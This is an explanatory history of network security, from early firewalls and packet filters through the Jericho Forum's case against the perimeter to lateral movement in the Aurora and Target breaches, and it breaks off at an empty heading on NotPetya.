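# From perimeter network security to zero-trust architecture

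## Firewalls and the trusted interior, 1988 to 1999

Perimeter security protects an organisation's computers by guarding the boundary of its network. A firewall, a device or program that passes or blocks traffic according to rules, stands between the internal network and the internet. People and machines behind the firewall get access to internal systems largely because of their location. Most organisations worked this way for roughly two decades, although from the early 2000s some security engineers argued for dropping the perimeter. Zero trust has since replaced this model in official guidance and at many large firms. It gives a request no advantage for coming from inside the network, and some component checks each request before letting it through. The best-known early example is BeyondCorp, which Google built during the 2010s.

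The change is still incomplete, and it now has a new use involving AI. Organisations give AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as reading files or calling services) access to internal networks, and developers confine AI systems in test environments behind boundaries that resemble the old network perimeters. A few networking terms make it easier to follow what the firewall's designers were trying to do and what they assumed.

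### Hosts, packets and ports

A host is any computer on a network. Hosts exchange data in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header containing the numeric addresses of the sending and receiving hosts. A router forwards packets from one network to another. Since one host may offer mail, remote login and file transfer, the header also contains port numbers, which direct the packet to the right program. Mail servers listen on port 25 by convention, and telnet, an early remote-login service, uses port 23. The program that opens the connection usually takes a spare port numbered above 1023. Wack and Carnahan (1994) explained in *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, that the two addresses and two ports are enough to identify a connection.

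Authentication establishes who someone is, for instance with a password, and authorisation determines what that person may do. A packet header helps little with either, because it identifies a machine rather than a person and the sending machine can fill in a false source address.

At the start of the 1990s, most networks had nothing to block connections from outside. *LAN Security* (1991) described the usual corporate or academic connection as a simple router, through which any outside computer could connect to any workstation.

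### The packet filter

The cheapest firewall is a router with a list of rules. It compares each packet's header with the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. The table below is a shortened version of an example by Wack and Carnahan, for a site whose addresses all begin with 123.4.

| Rule | Source address | Source port | Destination address | Destination port | Action |
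|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | above 1023 | 123.4.5.6 | 23 (remote login) | permit |
| 2 | any | above 1023 | 123.4.5.7 | 25 (mail) | permit |
| 3 | 129.6.48.254 | above 1023 | 123.4.5.9 | 119 (news feed) | permit |
| 4 | any | any | any | any | deny |

Suppose an outside machine at 198.51.100.20 sends a packet from its port 2044 to port 25 on 123.4.5.7. Rule 1 does not match because it covers a different destination. Rule 2 matches in every column, so the router passes the packet to the mail server. The same outsider then tries to log in to that server through port 23. Rule 1 permits remote login, but only to 123.4.5.6. Rule 2 covers the server but a different port, and rule 3 matches neither the machine nor the port. The router therefore applies rule 4 and drops the packet.

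Marcus Ranum, who built firewalls at Digital Equipment Corporation and then at Trusted Information Systems, described two policies in *Thinking About Firewalls*. A firewall can prohibit whatever its rules do not expressly permit, or permit whatever they do not expressly prohibit. Ranum preferred the first because it allows for the administrator's ignorance. Under the second, the administrator has to predict every dangerous thing that users might do.

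Filter rules are short but easy to get wrong. In *Firewall Gateways*, a book chapter written at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cheswick and Bellovin (1994) describe a site that wants its machines to be able to send mail out. The obvious rule allows traffic between any inside host and port 25 on any outside host. Because outsiders control their own ports, this rule also lets an attacker connect *from* port 25 to any port on any internal machine.

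The repair uses the ACK bit in the header of TCP, the protocol that most services use to hold a connection open. This bit is set in every ordinary TCP packet except the one that opens a connection. The filter lets inside hosts send anything to port 25 outside, but accepts packets coming back from port 25 only if the ACK bit is set, so an outsider can continue a connection but cannot start one. This still relies on the inside machine to reject packets that claim to continue a connection that was never opened, which Cheswick and Bellovin thought a fair assumption to date. UDP, a simpler protocol in which each message is independent, has no ACK bit. They advised cautious sites to ban nearly all outgoing UDP calls because the filter could not distinguish a reply from an attack.

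### The application gateway

An application gateway takes more work to build and gives tighter control. It relays a service but never forwards packets between the two networks. In Wack and Carnahan's example, an outside user who wants to log in to an internal host first connects to the gateway and enters the host's name. The gateway checks the user's address against its access rules and may ask for a one-time password. It then opens its own connection to the host, copies bytes between the two connections, and logs the session. The gateway blocks any service that has no relay program, or proxy.

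Because the relay handles one known service, it can apply rules about what the user is doing. *A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992) describes Digital's gateways, where the file-transfer proxy allowed unlimited incoming data but blocked all outgoing data. Digital had also built a telnet proxy that limited outgoing data to 1200 baud, about 120 characters a second, which was fast enough for typing commands but would discourage anyone from copying a large file out of the company.

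AT&T chose a looser design, the circuit gateway, which copies bytes for any outgoing connection without examining them. This let AT&T's users reach more services, but it did not provide the control over content that Digital wanted. With both designs, users had to log in twice or install modified programs, and they could not use a new service until someone wrote a proxy or adapted the software.

### Why guard one machine and not thousands

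The case for firewalls rested on a count of the insecure machines behind them. Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, reports that a sweep around the end of 1988 covered 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, one of the world's leading computing laboratories, and found over 300 with at least one known security hole. If holes fall independently, an intruder who tried ten machines at random would find at least one with a known hole about 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.77^10). The cause was neglect. A professor or researcher would install an operating system and then forget about it.

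Digital had over 30,000 machines on its internal network, and Ranum thought it unreasonable to assume that all of them were secure. When someone found a flaw in the mail software, Digital could repair the gateway at once and protect everything behind it. A site without a gateway had to repair every machine separately. Wack and Carnahan point out that a site running several versions of an operating system might not be able to do this at all, and they conclude that host-by-host security does not scale.

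Cheswick and Bellovin turned the argument into a mock proof in their book's *Introduction* (1994). All programs have bugs, and large programs have more than their size would suggest. A program that nobody runs can do no harm, so an exposed machine should run as few programs as possible, and small ones. Most computers cannot meet that standard and still be useful to their owners, so they belong behind a machine that can. Cheswick and Bellovin meant only the conclusion seriously, not the mathematics. A gateway has professional administrators, and it has few bad passwords because it has almost no ordinary users. They thought a large company would regard $30,000 of gateway hardware as good insurance.

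They also describe a security lapse of their own, which began when one of their gateways failed on a holiday weekend. The backup expert needed an account to diagnose the fault, so an operator created one named "guest" with no password, and nobody remembered to delete it. University students found it within a day and told their friends. If specialists could make this mistake on a machine they were watching, thousands of machines that nobody watched were unlikely to stay secure.

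It is harder to establish how well firewalls worked. Ranum reports that Digital's three gateways had run for over six years with no discovered break-in. That is a respectable record, but it comes from the builder, at a company that was installing similar gateways for customers, and it leaves out any intruder nobody noticed. Wack and Carnahan conceded that there were no firm statistics on how vulnerable internet sites were. The argument about scale was strong even without such figures. It showed that guarding one machine was feasible where guarding thousands was not, but it did not show that guarding the one made the thousands safe.

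### The AT&T gateway and the 1988 worm

The Morris worm of November 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, made the case vivid. According to *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective fifteen years later, it was the first worm to hit the internet and caused disruption on an unprecedented scale. It spread partly through flaws in two common programs: sendmail, which delivered mail, and fingerd, which gave out information about users.

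AT&T's official link to the internet at the time was a single computer named arpa. Cheswick credits a colleague, Dave Presotto, with its defences. Presotto had switched off packet forwarding between the two networks and let arpa open connections to the inside for only four services. He had also rejected sendmail as too complicated and dangerous, and installed a different mail program. The finger service was gone as well. The worm found neither of the programs it needed, and AT&T's internal network escaped infection.

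Cheswick adds that there was a second, unguarded link to the outside. Only a few machines at the far end could use it, and they were down before the worm could cross. "We got lucky," he writes. If arpa had been infected, it would not have stopped the worm from spreading inside. The worm's first connection inward would have used the mail service, which the rules permitted. Its second would have run from the newly infected inside machine back out to arpa, which the rules also permitted. AT&T's escape therefore owed at least as much to luck and Presotto's distaste for one mail program as to the firewall.

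Cheswick's broader lesson was that all of arpa's protection had left the internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". He considered this a shortcoming, and his team scanned internal machines and pestered their administrators about the holes. Ranum quoted the phrase two years later and concluded that, with 30,000 machines inside, the outer protection needed to be very strong. Most of the industry sided with Ranum, at least in practice. Later in the decade, *A Multi-Dimensional Approach to Internet Security* noted that until recently firewalls had often been the only security mechanism in use.

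Cheswick designed arpa's replacement on the assumption that attackers would break into its outer machine. The new gateway used two computers joined by a private link. The outer one, inet, faced the internet and held nothing secret. The inner one, r70, offered inet only three services: mail delivery to approved machines, logging, and login for callers who passed a test. To test a caller, r70 sent a random number, which the caller typed into a calculator-sized device that cost about $50. The device encrypted the number with a secret key, and the caller typed back the result, which an eavesdropper could not reuse.

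Internal machines that trusted r70 let the caller in without another password. Most AT&T machines did not trust r70 and required their own password, which then crossed the internet unencrypted. Cheswick said that neither outcome was satisfactory.

### The four perimeter assumptions

Cheswick and Bellovin defined a firewall by three properties: all traffic in either direction must pass through it, only authorised traffic may pass, and the firewall itself is immune to penetration. They called these design goals and conceded that a real firewall might miss one. Trusting the interior also requires assumptions about the people and machines inside. The people who built firewalls had doubts about all four assumptions behind this arrangement: that all traffic passes through the gateway, that the gateway can judge it, that insiders are safe, and that location shows who someone is.

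AT&T's forgotten link was one way for traffic to bypass the gateway, and telephone lines provided many more. Ranum warned that a single enterprising employee with a fast modem could compromise the whole network by opening a connection. Cheswick and Bellovin knew of a hacker who had come in through a bank of modems and attacked a firewall from the inside. One of them also had a workstation attached to the gateway's network for monitoring, with its transmit wires cut so that it could only listen. He accidentally tried to connect from it to the outside, and the connection worked. Someone had added another router to the gateway's network for experiments and misconfigured it, so that it advertised a path to the internet throughout the company. The workstation's packets went out through that router, and the replies came back on the receive wires, which were still intact. Cheswick's earlier paper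 had made the general point that a locked front door is useless "if the back wall of the house is ...". AT&T constantly watched for new links because it could not rule them out.

Traffic that passed the gateway could still carry an attack that the gateway could not recognise. In 1993 it emerged that certain header lines in a mail message could make sendmail misbehave. AT&T's firewall, like many others, largely ignored such headers and passed them to internal machines running sendmail. Cheswick and Bellovin noted that a filter for the known flaws would still have left them exposed to flaws discovered the following year. Wack and Carnahan made a similar point about viruses, which a sender could encode or compress in too many ways for any firewall to scan for them accurately. An insider with a helper outside could also wrap forbidden packets in an allowed service, a trick known as tunnelling.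 Ranum had tunnelled full network access through a firewall inside the messages that computers use to look up each other's names.

The assumption about insiders was partly a deliberate choice to avoid controls that would achieve little. In *How to Build an Application-Level Gateway* (1994), Cheswick and Bellovin set out a policy of trusting employees with the company's secrets but not trusting its system administrators to keep machines secure. An employee who wanted to steal data could carry it out on a pocket-sized tape, so strict limits on outgoing file transfers would do little to prevent theft. However, an intruder who takes over an internal machine becomes indistinguishable from an insider on the network. Ranum used the term "zone of risk" for the set of machines open to direct attack. A firewall shrinks the zone to the gateway or a few hosts. If the gateway falls, the zone can expand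 again to the entire network, and the intruder goes "island hopping" from one machine to the next. Cheswick and Bellovin recommended internal firewalls around sensitive areas for this reason, and AT&T used them.

Some of the most ordinary software of the period accepted a user's location in place of proof of identity. The rlogin service let a user move from one machine to another without a password if the second machine was configured to trust the first. The security argument for this was that it kept passwords off the network, where eavesdroppers could collect them. A tutorial by Bellovin (1999) still presented the choice as one between passwords that a wiretapper could pick up and a login that relied on the caller's address, with the comment "Choose your poison." Trust of this kind also spread further than anyone had decided it should. If machine A accepts users from B, and B accepts users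 from C, then A in effect accepts users from C, even if A's administrator has never heard of C.

Cheswick and Bellovin used addresses mainly to tell inside machines from outside ones, and only because their router rejected outside packets with forged internal addresses. That check did not stop forgery by machines inside the network. Wack and Carnahan describe an attacker who waits until a colleague's computer is off for the night, gives another machine the same name and address, and opens the colleague's files on the server. The file-sharing system, NFS, could not distinguish the two machines. It granted access by host, so an administrator who wanted to admit one user of a machine had to admit all its users.

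## Laptops, cloud services and the case against the perimeter, 1999 to 2013

The people who built the first firewalls doubted all four perimeter assumptions. Those doubts mattered less while most employees worked inside the building and the company kept its data there. Between 1999 and 2013, companies sent staff home with laptops, connected their networks to their suppliers' networks, and moved some of their data onto other firms' computers. Each change weakened at least one assumption. By 2004, a group of large companies was campaigning to stop relying on the perimeter as the main defence.

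### How a VPN extends the trusted interior

An employee with a laptop in a hotel is outside the firewall, which blocks connections to the company's internal systems. A virtual private network, or VPN, gets round this with an encrypted link that places the laptop on the internal network. A typical connection works like this:

1. Software on the laptop contacts a VPN gateway at the edge of the company's network. The user logs in, perhaps with a password and a code from a small electronic token.
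2. The laptop and the gateway agree on secret keys, and the gateway gives the laptop an internal address.
3. When the user opens a file on an internal server, the laptop builds an ordinary packet addressed to that server. It encrypts the whole packet and puts it inside a second packet addressed to the gateway.
4. The gateway removes the outer packet, decrypts the inner one and forwards it. The server receives a packet from an internal address and treats it like one from a desk down the corridor.

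A VPN's encryption stops eavesdroppers but does not secure the laptop itself. Bellovin (1999), in *Distributed Firewalls*, noted that remote machines on an ordinary VPN have "full access to the inside". He also saw a problem when the VPN was disconnected, because the laptop was then on the open internet with no firewall in front of it. While the VPN was connected, a company could protect the laptop's web browsing only by routing it into the corporate network and back out, which was slow and often against company rules.

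*RPC Overflow Vulnerability* (Bourbeau, 2003) describes a worm infection at a company with about 2,500 machines at its main site and 300 at a second. The company had two sets of firewalls, scanned for viruses at three layers, and required token codes from VPN users. The Nachi worm still got in in 2003, apparently through a VPN user whose computer lacked a Microsoft patch, but it reached only a small number of workstations and routers. Bourbeau, who managed the response, blamed the lack of any process for patching home machines and poor handling of internal machines that had missed the patch.

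The login check had presumably worked, since the user was entitled to connect. The mistake was assuming that a machine on the internal network is safe. An internal address also no longer showed where a machine was. Bourbeau adds that the company's VPN equipment could limit a user to particular hosts, so full access was the result of how it was configured.

### Partners, web ports and infected laptops

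Suppliers and customers needed access as well. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) draws on interviews with four corporate security chiefs who had faced these demands. Paul Dorey, who worked at Barclays and then BP, recalled pressure to let staff reach systems outside the company and to let outsiders reach its internal systems. Oil companies took data from firms that did seismic surveys or maintained rigs, and some employees worked on other companies' premises. Each arrangement could require another exception in the firewall. Paul Simmonds recalled that AstraZeneca's firewall had 2,500 rules, none of them documented, for a network with 137,000 active addresses.

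Some partner connections bypassed the firewall, contrary to the assumption that all traffic passes through the gateway. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), found that the owner's corporate firewall had blocked the port that the worm used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's firm, crossed the line, and spread through the corporate network to the plant. Operators lost a safety display for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for just over six hours. The plant's control and protection functions kept working, and the NRC did not consider the event significant.

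The assumption that the gateway could judge the traffic failed more gradually. Almost every company had to let mail and web traffic through. *World without frontiers*, a trade-press article by Howells from about 2006, lists among the causes of the perimeter's erosion that software vendors had begun to wrap their products' own protocols inside web protocols. A packet filter that checks only addresses and ports cannot tell such a program from someone reading a web page. Ranum had used tunnelling in the early 1990s to show that an insider could defeat a firewall, and vendors now shipped products that depended on the same technique. A gateway that examined content could do better unless the two ends encrypted their traffic, because the firewall generally did not have the keys, as Bellovin observed.

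Laptops could also carry an attack past the network perimeter. The Blaster worm of August 2003 spread between Windows computers without any action by their users. Morrison's *Blaster Revisited* describes an outbreak at an electricity company. The company's payment terminals, which connected over the internet, failed first, and its security staff hoped that the internal network would be safe. Then a contractor connected an infected laptop to the network in a guest office. The worm spread to a security desk computer that stored badge photographs, and from there to a personnel server that nobody had patched because the company was about to retire it. The server infected staff laptops on which the patch had silently failed to install. In all, the worm infected about 500 internal systems.

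Morrison, who worked for the security firm Symantec, says this story is "based upon actual circumstances" at more than one enterprise, so the details may not all come from one company. Two years later, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported an infection by the same route. According to *DOT's Security Off Track* (ASIS International, 2005), the Zotob worm infected 700 of the department's computers after a contractor connected a laptop, against the department's policy. The inspector general also found that about half the computers at the Federal Railroad Administration missed routine vulnerability checks because their users were mostly at home or travelling.

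### Smartphones and cloud services

Laptops came back to the office, where administrators could inspect them, but smartphones connected through the mobile network and might never join the company's. Companies also moved data outside their networks by using cloud services, which another firm runs on its own computers and customers reach over the internet.

Suppose a company moves its mail to a cloud provider and an employee reads a message on a phone. The message goes from the provider's data centre over the mobile network to the phone without crossing the company's network, so the company's firewall can neither inspect nor block it. The company could make the phone connect through a VPN first, but that would bring back the detour that Bellovin had criticised. Otherwise the provider has to decide who may read the mail. All its customers connect from outside its network, and it can't recognise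 a company's internal addresses unless the company arranges for it to do so.

Information Age's *Borderless business* concluded that mobile devices and remote work had made it impossible to define an organisation's boundaries clearly. Cisco's *Borderless World* added cloud computing and social networking to the causes. Cisco had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold network equipment, but organisations with less to gain reported similar pressures. *Management of Risks Associated with De-Perimeterisation* (Lee, 2009) found that budget cuts had exposed even a law-enforcement agency to the same change.

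### Bellovin's distributed firewall

Bellovin had proposed a remedy in 1999, before most of this happened. An administrator would still write one central policy, and the software that companies already used to install updates would copy it to every machine. Each machine would then enforce the policy by accepting or rejecting packets itself.

The rules identified machines by certificate. A certificate is a digitally signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key, and a machine proves that the name is its own by using the matching secret key. IPsec, a protocol that encrypts and authenticates packets, would carry out the check. Bellovin's sample policy amounts to four rules:

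| Traffic | Permitted sender | Permitted receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | anyone | the machine with the mail gateway's certificate |
| Mail | the machine with the mail gateway's certificate | any machine with a company certificate |
| Clock signals | one fixed address | any machine with a company certificate |
| Outgoing connections | any machine with a company certificate | anyone |

Suppose an intruder controls one desktop computer and tries to exploit a flaw in the mail software on another. A conventional firewall cannot stop this because the packets never reach the boundary. Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues concluded in *Implementing a Distributed Firewall* that everyone on the protected side of such a firewall is effectively trusted. Under Bellovin's scheme, the second computer checks the sender's certificate, finds that it does not belong to the mail gateway, and drops the packet.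 It would do the same at an employee's home, with or without a VPN connection.

The scheme also dealt with an old weakness of packet filters, which could not reliably distinguish a reply from an attack using only the packet's header. The host can make this distinction by checking whether the packet answers a request it sent.

Certificates could also carry version numbers. When someone discovered a flaw, the administrator could send out new certificates with the patch and set every host to reject the old ones. A machine that missed the patch would lose its privileges, even if it was in the head office. If Bourbeau's company had worked this way, the unpatched VPN computer would have been treated as an outside machine.

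Bellovin's slides for a talk that August had one page headed "Firewalls are Obsolescent" and the next headed "But Firewalls are Necessary". Nine of the 13 security advisories issued in 1998 by CERT, a US centre for handling internet security incidents, concerned buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker run code. Using encryption to verify who sent a packet does not fix a program that mishandles it. A firewall could also shield the many older applications that lacked strong authentication.

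Bellovin's scheme had its own weak points. Users might tamper with the policy on their machines, although he replied that a determined insider could get round a conventional firewall too. Detecting intrusions would be somewhat harder because each host would have to report what it detected to a central point. The certificate identified a machine, so an intruder who took over the mail gateway could still attack the mail software on every computer inside. In Computerworld's *Newer more powerful firewalls emerge*, Raphael Reich of Check Point, which sold both kinds of firewall, accepted that a perimeter firewall does not protect against "the bad guys inside the network" but advised customers not to replace it.

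### The Jericho Forum

The campaign against the perimeter came from customers rather than researchers. Spencer and Pizio trace the word "de-perimeterised" to a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail's research group. Measham was interested in cash machines whose canisters stain the banknotes with ink if a thief forces them open. Stained notes are worthless to the thief, so the bank can use a lighter machine and put it in more places. Measham concluded that security should start from what is valuable, and to whom. Encryption is the nearest equivalent to the ink for a company's data, because it makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key.

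Security chiefs from Royal Mail, the chemical company ICI, BP and Standard Chartered Bank took up the idea. According to Howells, they met informally from the summer of 2003 and founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004 under The Open Group, an industry standards body. Spencer and Pizio date the formal start to 2003. The forum was named after the biblical city whose walls fell down. By May 2004 the participants included Boeing, HSBC, Pfizer and the UK Cabinet Office. The participants thought vendors were building the wrong products because customers had never told them what to build, and their budgets were large enough to make vendors listen.

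Simmonds (2004), by then at ICI, made the case in *De-perimeterisation*, a presentation at a security conference. He argued that most attacks would easily cross the perimeter in mail, web or encrypted traffic, and that a single infected PC inside was enough for Blaster to spread. The border, he said, had become a sieve that stopped only "the lumps". He also argued on commercial grounds that extending the private network to a new sales office took one to six months, while an office that needed only an internet connection could open in days.

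Simmonds set out four phases. Companies would first move services for outsiders beyond the perimeter. They would then soften the perimeter while encrypting and authenticating connections inside it. In the third phase, they would do without a perimeter and check each connection against the user's rights to the data. In the last, the data would carry its own protection. A file copied to another server would keep its original permissions, rather than take on those of the new server as files did in 2004. His chart of when companies would adopt these phases ended in 2008.

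The Jericho Forum published its principles as eleven "commandments", which had reached version 1.2 by May 2007. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Match the protection to the asset, and put it as close to the asset as possible.
- Use open protocols with security built in.
- Make every device able to enforce its own security policy on an untrusted network, including the open internet.
- Have users and devices prove their identity to each other, in a form that other organisations can accept.
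- Control access to data through attributes of the data itself, and protect it in storage, in transit and in use.
- Divide powers over valuable data, so that even administrators are subject to independent control.

Under the Forum's first commandment, boundary firewalls "may continue to provide basic network protection", but individual systems and data would have to protect themselves. Under the sixth, the level of trust could vary with location, the user's role and the risk of the transaction, so location still mattered but was only one factor among several.

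### The critics and the replies

The Forum's position on firewalls was easy to misread. Simmonds declared border security obsolete in the subtitle of his talk, but said on a slide that de-perimeterisation did not mean simply removing it. Hachman (2004), in *Researchers Debate Information Security at Black Hat*, reported that Simmonds did not advocate dropping firewalls altogether. Analysts at Securosis later insisted that some of the Forum's early press releases had told people to do exactly that. By 2006, the Forum held that firewalls were still necessary but would gradually fall out of use as secure protocols replaced them.

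A more serious difficulty was the weakness of ordinary computers. In *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a post on the TaoSecurity blog, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich agreed that hosts should be able to defend themselves but pointed out that operating systems had not been built to survive on the public internet. If security rests entirely with the host, a company has no control left once the host is compromised. Bejtlich asked what would stop a worm at a company that had given up its perimeter controls and internal network divisions. Scott Bradner of Harvard, in a column for Network World (2007), liked the Forum's direction but did not expect most corporations to follow it fully any time soon, partly because of the state of Microsoft's operating systems.

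Simmonds's point about the single infected PC answers half of Bejtlich's question. It shows that an outer wall will not stop a worm that someone carries in, but it is not an argument against internal walls. The outbreaks of 2003 also support the critics' position on hosts. Microsoft had released the patch for Slammer's flaw six months before the worm appeared, and the one for Blaster's 26 days before. Updated machines could have resisted both worms, but a great many had not been updated. Simmonds himself put patching first on a list of unsolved problems. After its infection, Davis-Besse installed the missing patch and put a new firewall between the plant and the corporate network, which is roughly what each side would have advised. The Forum called moving barriers inward "shrinking perimeters".

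Other critics defended the perimeter as one layer among several. David Emm of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told Howells that a gateway could stop many mail worms simply by blocking program files, and that it was easy to update in an emergency. Simmonds replied that de-perimeterisation added to defence in depth, and that a flawed firewall contributed "an extra layer of complexity, not an extra layer of security". His point about flawed firewalls was correct but did not answer Emm, who had described a gateway that worked.

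The lack of standards was a stronger objection. Faizel Lakhani of ConSentry Networks, which sold a rival approach, said that standardisation took years and that companies could not wait. Simmonds's own slides listed gaps in data classification and in authentication between companies. The Forum said that it would encourage standards instead of writing them, and it ran a design competition to show what was already possible. *The Jericho Forum* (Olovsson and Bodley-Scott, 2005) describes the winning design, which used existing open protocols such as IPsec and the login system Kerberos. The design handled authentication and authorisation centrally, so individual servers did not need to implement them. Old servers that nobody could modify could have a separate device in front of them to handle security. This was good evidence that a company could start without waiting for new standards, but it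 did not show that one company's system would accept another's users.

Chris Hoff, of the security firm Crossbeam Systems, thought none of this was new. He called it common-sense risk management under a long name and said the problem needed "to be solved, not renamed". Bellovin's paper had indeed described central policy, self-defending hosts and cryptographic identity about four years before the Forum existed. Unlike a research paper, the Forum could add the demands of large customers.

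### Closure and influence

In October 2013 the Forum declared success and closed. The Open Group's *Security and Jericho Forum* (2013) describes its mission as establishing de-perimeterisation "as an accepted fact in the language of information security", and cites its effect on cloud computing and on employees' use of their own devices. This is the campaigners' own claim about what security professionals had come to accept, and it does not count the companies that had reached any of Simmonds's four phases.

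Spencer and Pizio find better evidence of the Forum's influence in later documents. John Kindervag's 2010 report introducing the Zero Trust model credits the Forum in a footnote, and the US standard of 2020 also acknowledges it. Spencer and Pizio argue that the Forum had mostly described what was wrong with the old architecture, while "Zero Trust" named a new one that vendors knew how to sell. Their study draws on the Forum's archives and its founders' recollections, which could exaggerate the Forum's importance. But they also point to a parallel project at the US Department of Defense, which had been designing a network called Black Core that encrypted traffic from end to end so that it could cross hostile territory. Black Core needed many of the same technologies, and Spencer and Pizio think it may have prepared the US government for the idea.

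## How intruders spread through trusted networks, 2009 to 2017

Patching stops a worm like Blaster, but it does much less against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password. Stolen credentials (passwords, or anything else a computer accepts as proof of identity) played a part in the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target and the 2017 NotPetya attack. They may also have played a part in the 2009 attack on Google, but Google did not publish enough to confirm it.

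### Lateral movement

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others inside the network, which Ranum had called island hopping. It usually goes like this:

1. The intruder gains a foothold, by taking over one machine or one account. It is often an unimportant one, such as the computer of someone who opened an infected attachment.
2. The intruder collects the credentials stored on that machine. Office computers keep some in memory so that people don't have to type a password each time they open a file on another machine. If an administrator has logged in recently, the administrator's credentials may be there too.
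3. The intruder uses these credentials to log in to other machines, and searches each of those in turn.
4. Eventually some credential opens a valuable system, such as a customer database, and the intruder copies or destroys what is there.

A firewall at the boundary may catch the beginning or end of this sequence, when the infected email comes in and the stolen data goes out. The steps in between don't cross the boundary. An intruder can search a machine for credentials without sending any packets, and a login from a desktop computer to a server one floor up travels only over internal cables. Even a firewall between the two machines might let the packets through, because they look like an employee logging in. The server then accepts the login because the password is correct.

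How far the intruder gets depends on how much access the company has given its users. Hummer (2017) interviewed two specialists for an IBM blog. One said that companies give users more rights than their jobs require because it saves trouble when the jobs change. The other thought this especially dangerous with administrators, many of whom have privileges across the whole company and do not separate them from their everyday work. IBM sells access-management software, so it had a commercial reason to raise the subject.

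### Blast radius

The blast radius of an attack is everything the attacker can reach after compromising one account or machine. An invented example shows why a company might try to reduce it as well as keep intruders out.

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised by an intruder in any month. The chance that none is compromised in a given month is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so at least one is compromised in about 63 per cent of months. The chance of a full year without a compromise is about six in a million. If the company made every machine twenty times safer, at least one would still be compromised in about 5 per cent of months and about 45 per cent of years.

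The company also runs 200 internal services. On an open internal network, an intruder with one foothold may reach all of them. If every service checks its caller and the stolen account may use only 12, the intruder can reach only those. A break-in is just as likely, but it exposes 94 per cent fewer services.

The example treats the compromises as independent, but a flaw shared by all 1,000 machines could lead to hundreds of compromises in an afternoon. It also assumes that the intruder steals no further credentials. If an administrator with rights to all 200 services has logged in to the compromised machine, the checks may achieve nothing, because each service will accept the administrator's credentials from anyone who presents them. The checks may also achieve nothing if the intruder takes over the system that authenticates everyone, as some attackers later did.

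### Google, 2009

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed the attack now known as Operation Aurora, which Google had detected in mid-December 2009. The attackers, who Google said were operating from China, had broken into its corporate infrastructure and stolen intellectual property. Google found that they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals.

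Google believed that one of the attackers' main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had largely failed. They appeared to have reached two accounts, where they saw only subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

Google's post did not disclose how the attackers got in, how they moved from there to the intellectual property, how long they had been inside before December, or what the theft cost. The day after the post, Esler (2010), in *Google's response to being attacked by China*, attributed the hacks to targeted phishing, which means deceptive messages written for particular people. That may well be right, but Google mentioned phishing only in connection with a separate discovery, that outsiders had been reading the mail of dozens of rights advocates. Google thought those outsiders had probably tricked the users or infected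 their computers, without breaching Google itself.

Aurora is therefore poor evidence about how intruders spread. But it does count against the assumption that insiders are safe, since outsiders reached valuable material on the corporate systems of a company with unusually strong engineers. Google wrote in the same post that it had already made "infrastructure and architectural improvements". Over the following years, it rebuilt its staff's access to internal systems so that access no longer depended on being on Google's network.

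### Target, 2013

Much more is public about the Target breach. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press articles and experts' analyses. Target had not finished its own investigation at the time, and some details come from unnamed investigators and former employees.

Attackers got into Target's network through a supplier, Fazio Mechanical Services. Fazio, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, had remote access to the network for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. At least two months before the breach, attackers reportedly sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login. Investigators said Fazio relied on a free anti-malware program meant for home users, which did not scan in real time. A former Target manager said the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second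 proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2013 | The attackers enter Target's network |
| 15 to 28 November | They install malware on a small number of tills |
| 30 November | The malware is on most tills; the attackers install software to move the data out, which sets off alerts |
| 2 December | Stolen data starts to leave the network; more alerts follow |
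| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach internally and removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | Target announces the theft of 40 million card accounts |
| 10 January 2014 | Target announces that the thieves also took personal details of up to 70 million customers |

The attackers reached most of Target's tills 18 days after first entering its network, and Target learned of the breach 12 days later. The malware read card details from a till's memory just before the till sent them off for payment. It was a modified version of a program that criminals could buy for about $2,000. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

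The attackers probably used Fazio's login to enter Target's billing system, but no public account explains how they got from there to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought it likely that the billing portal was not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Other analysts suggested that the attackers had used a default account that came with IT management software. Either explanation would fit the usual pattern of lateral movement, but both are informed guesses.

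Unlike the middle of the attack, its last stage was visible at the network boundary. The thieves gathered about 11 gigabytes of card data on Target's own servers, then sent it out over two weeks using an ordinary file-transfer service without encryption. At least one of the receiving servers was in Russia. The transfers ran between ten in the morning and six in the evening, presumably to blend in with a busy shop's traffic. Target's intrusion-detection software reportedly raised an alert each time the transfer malware was installed and decoded the addresses where the data was going. Nobody acted on the alerts, and Target's security team had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. The committee's staff accepted that an alert with a generic name might have looked like another false alarm.

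Target had trusted a contractor as if it were a safe insider, although Target did not control the contractor's security. The company had obtained certification under the card industry's security standard in September 2013, so if the intruders reached the tills through the billing system, they used a weakness that remained after a formal assessment. The committee's staff counted as many as 110 million stolen records but gave no figure for the financial loss.

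### NotPetya, 2017

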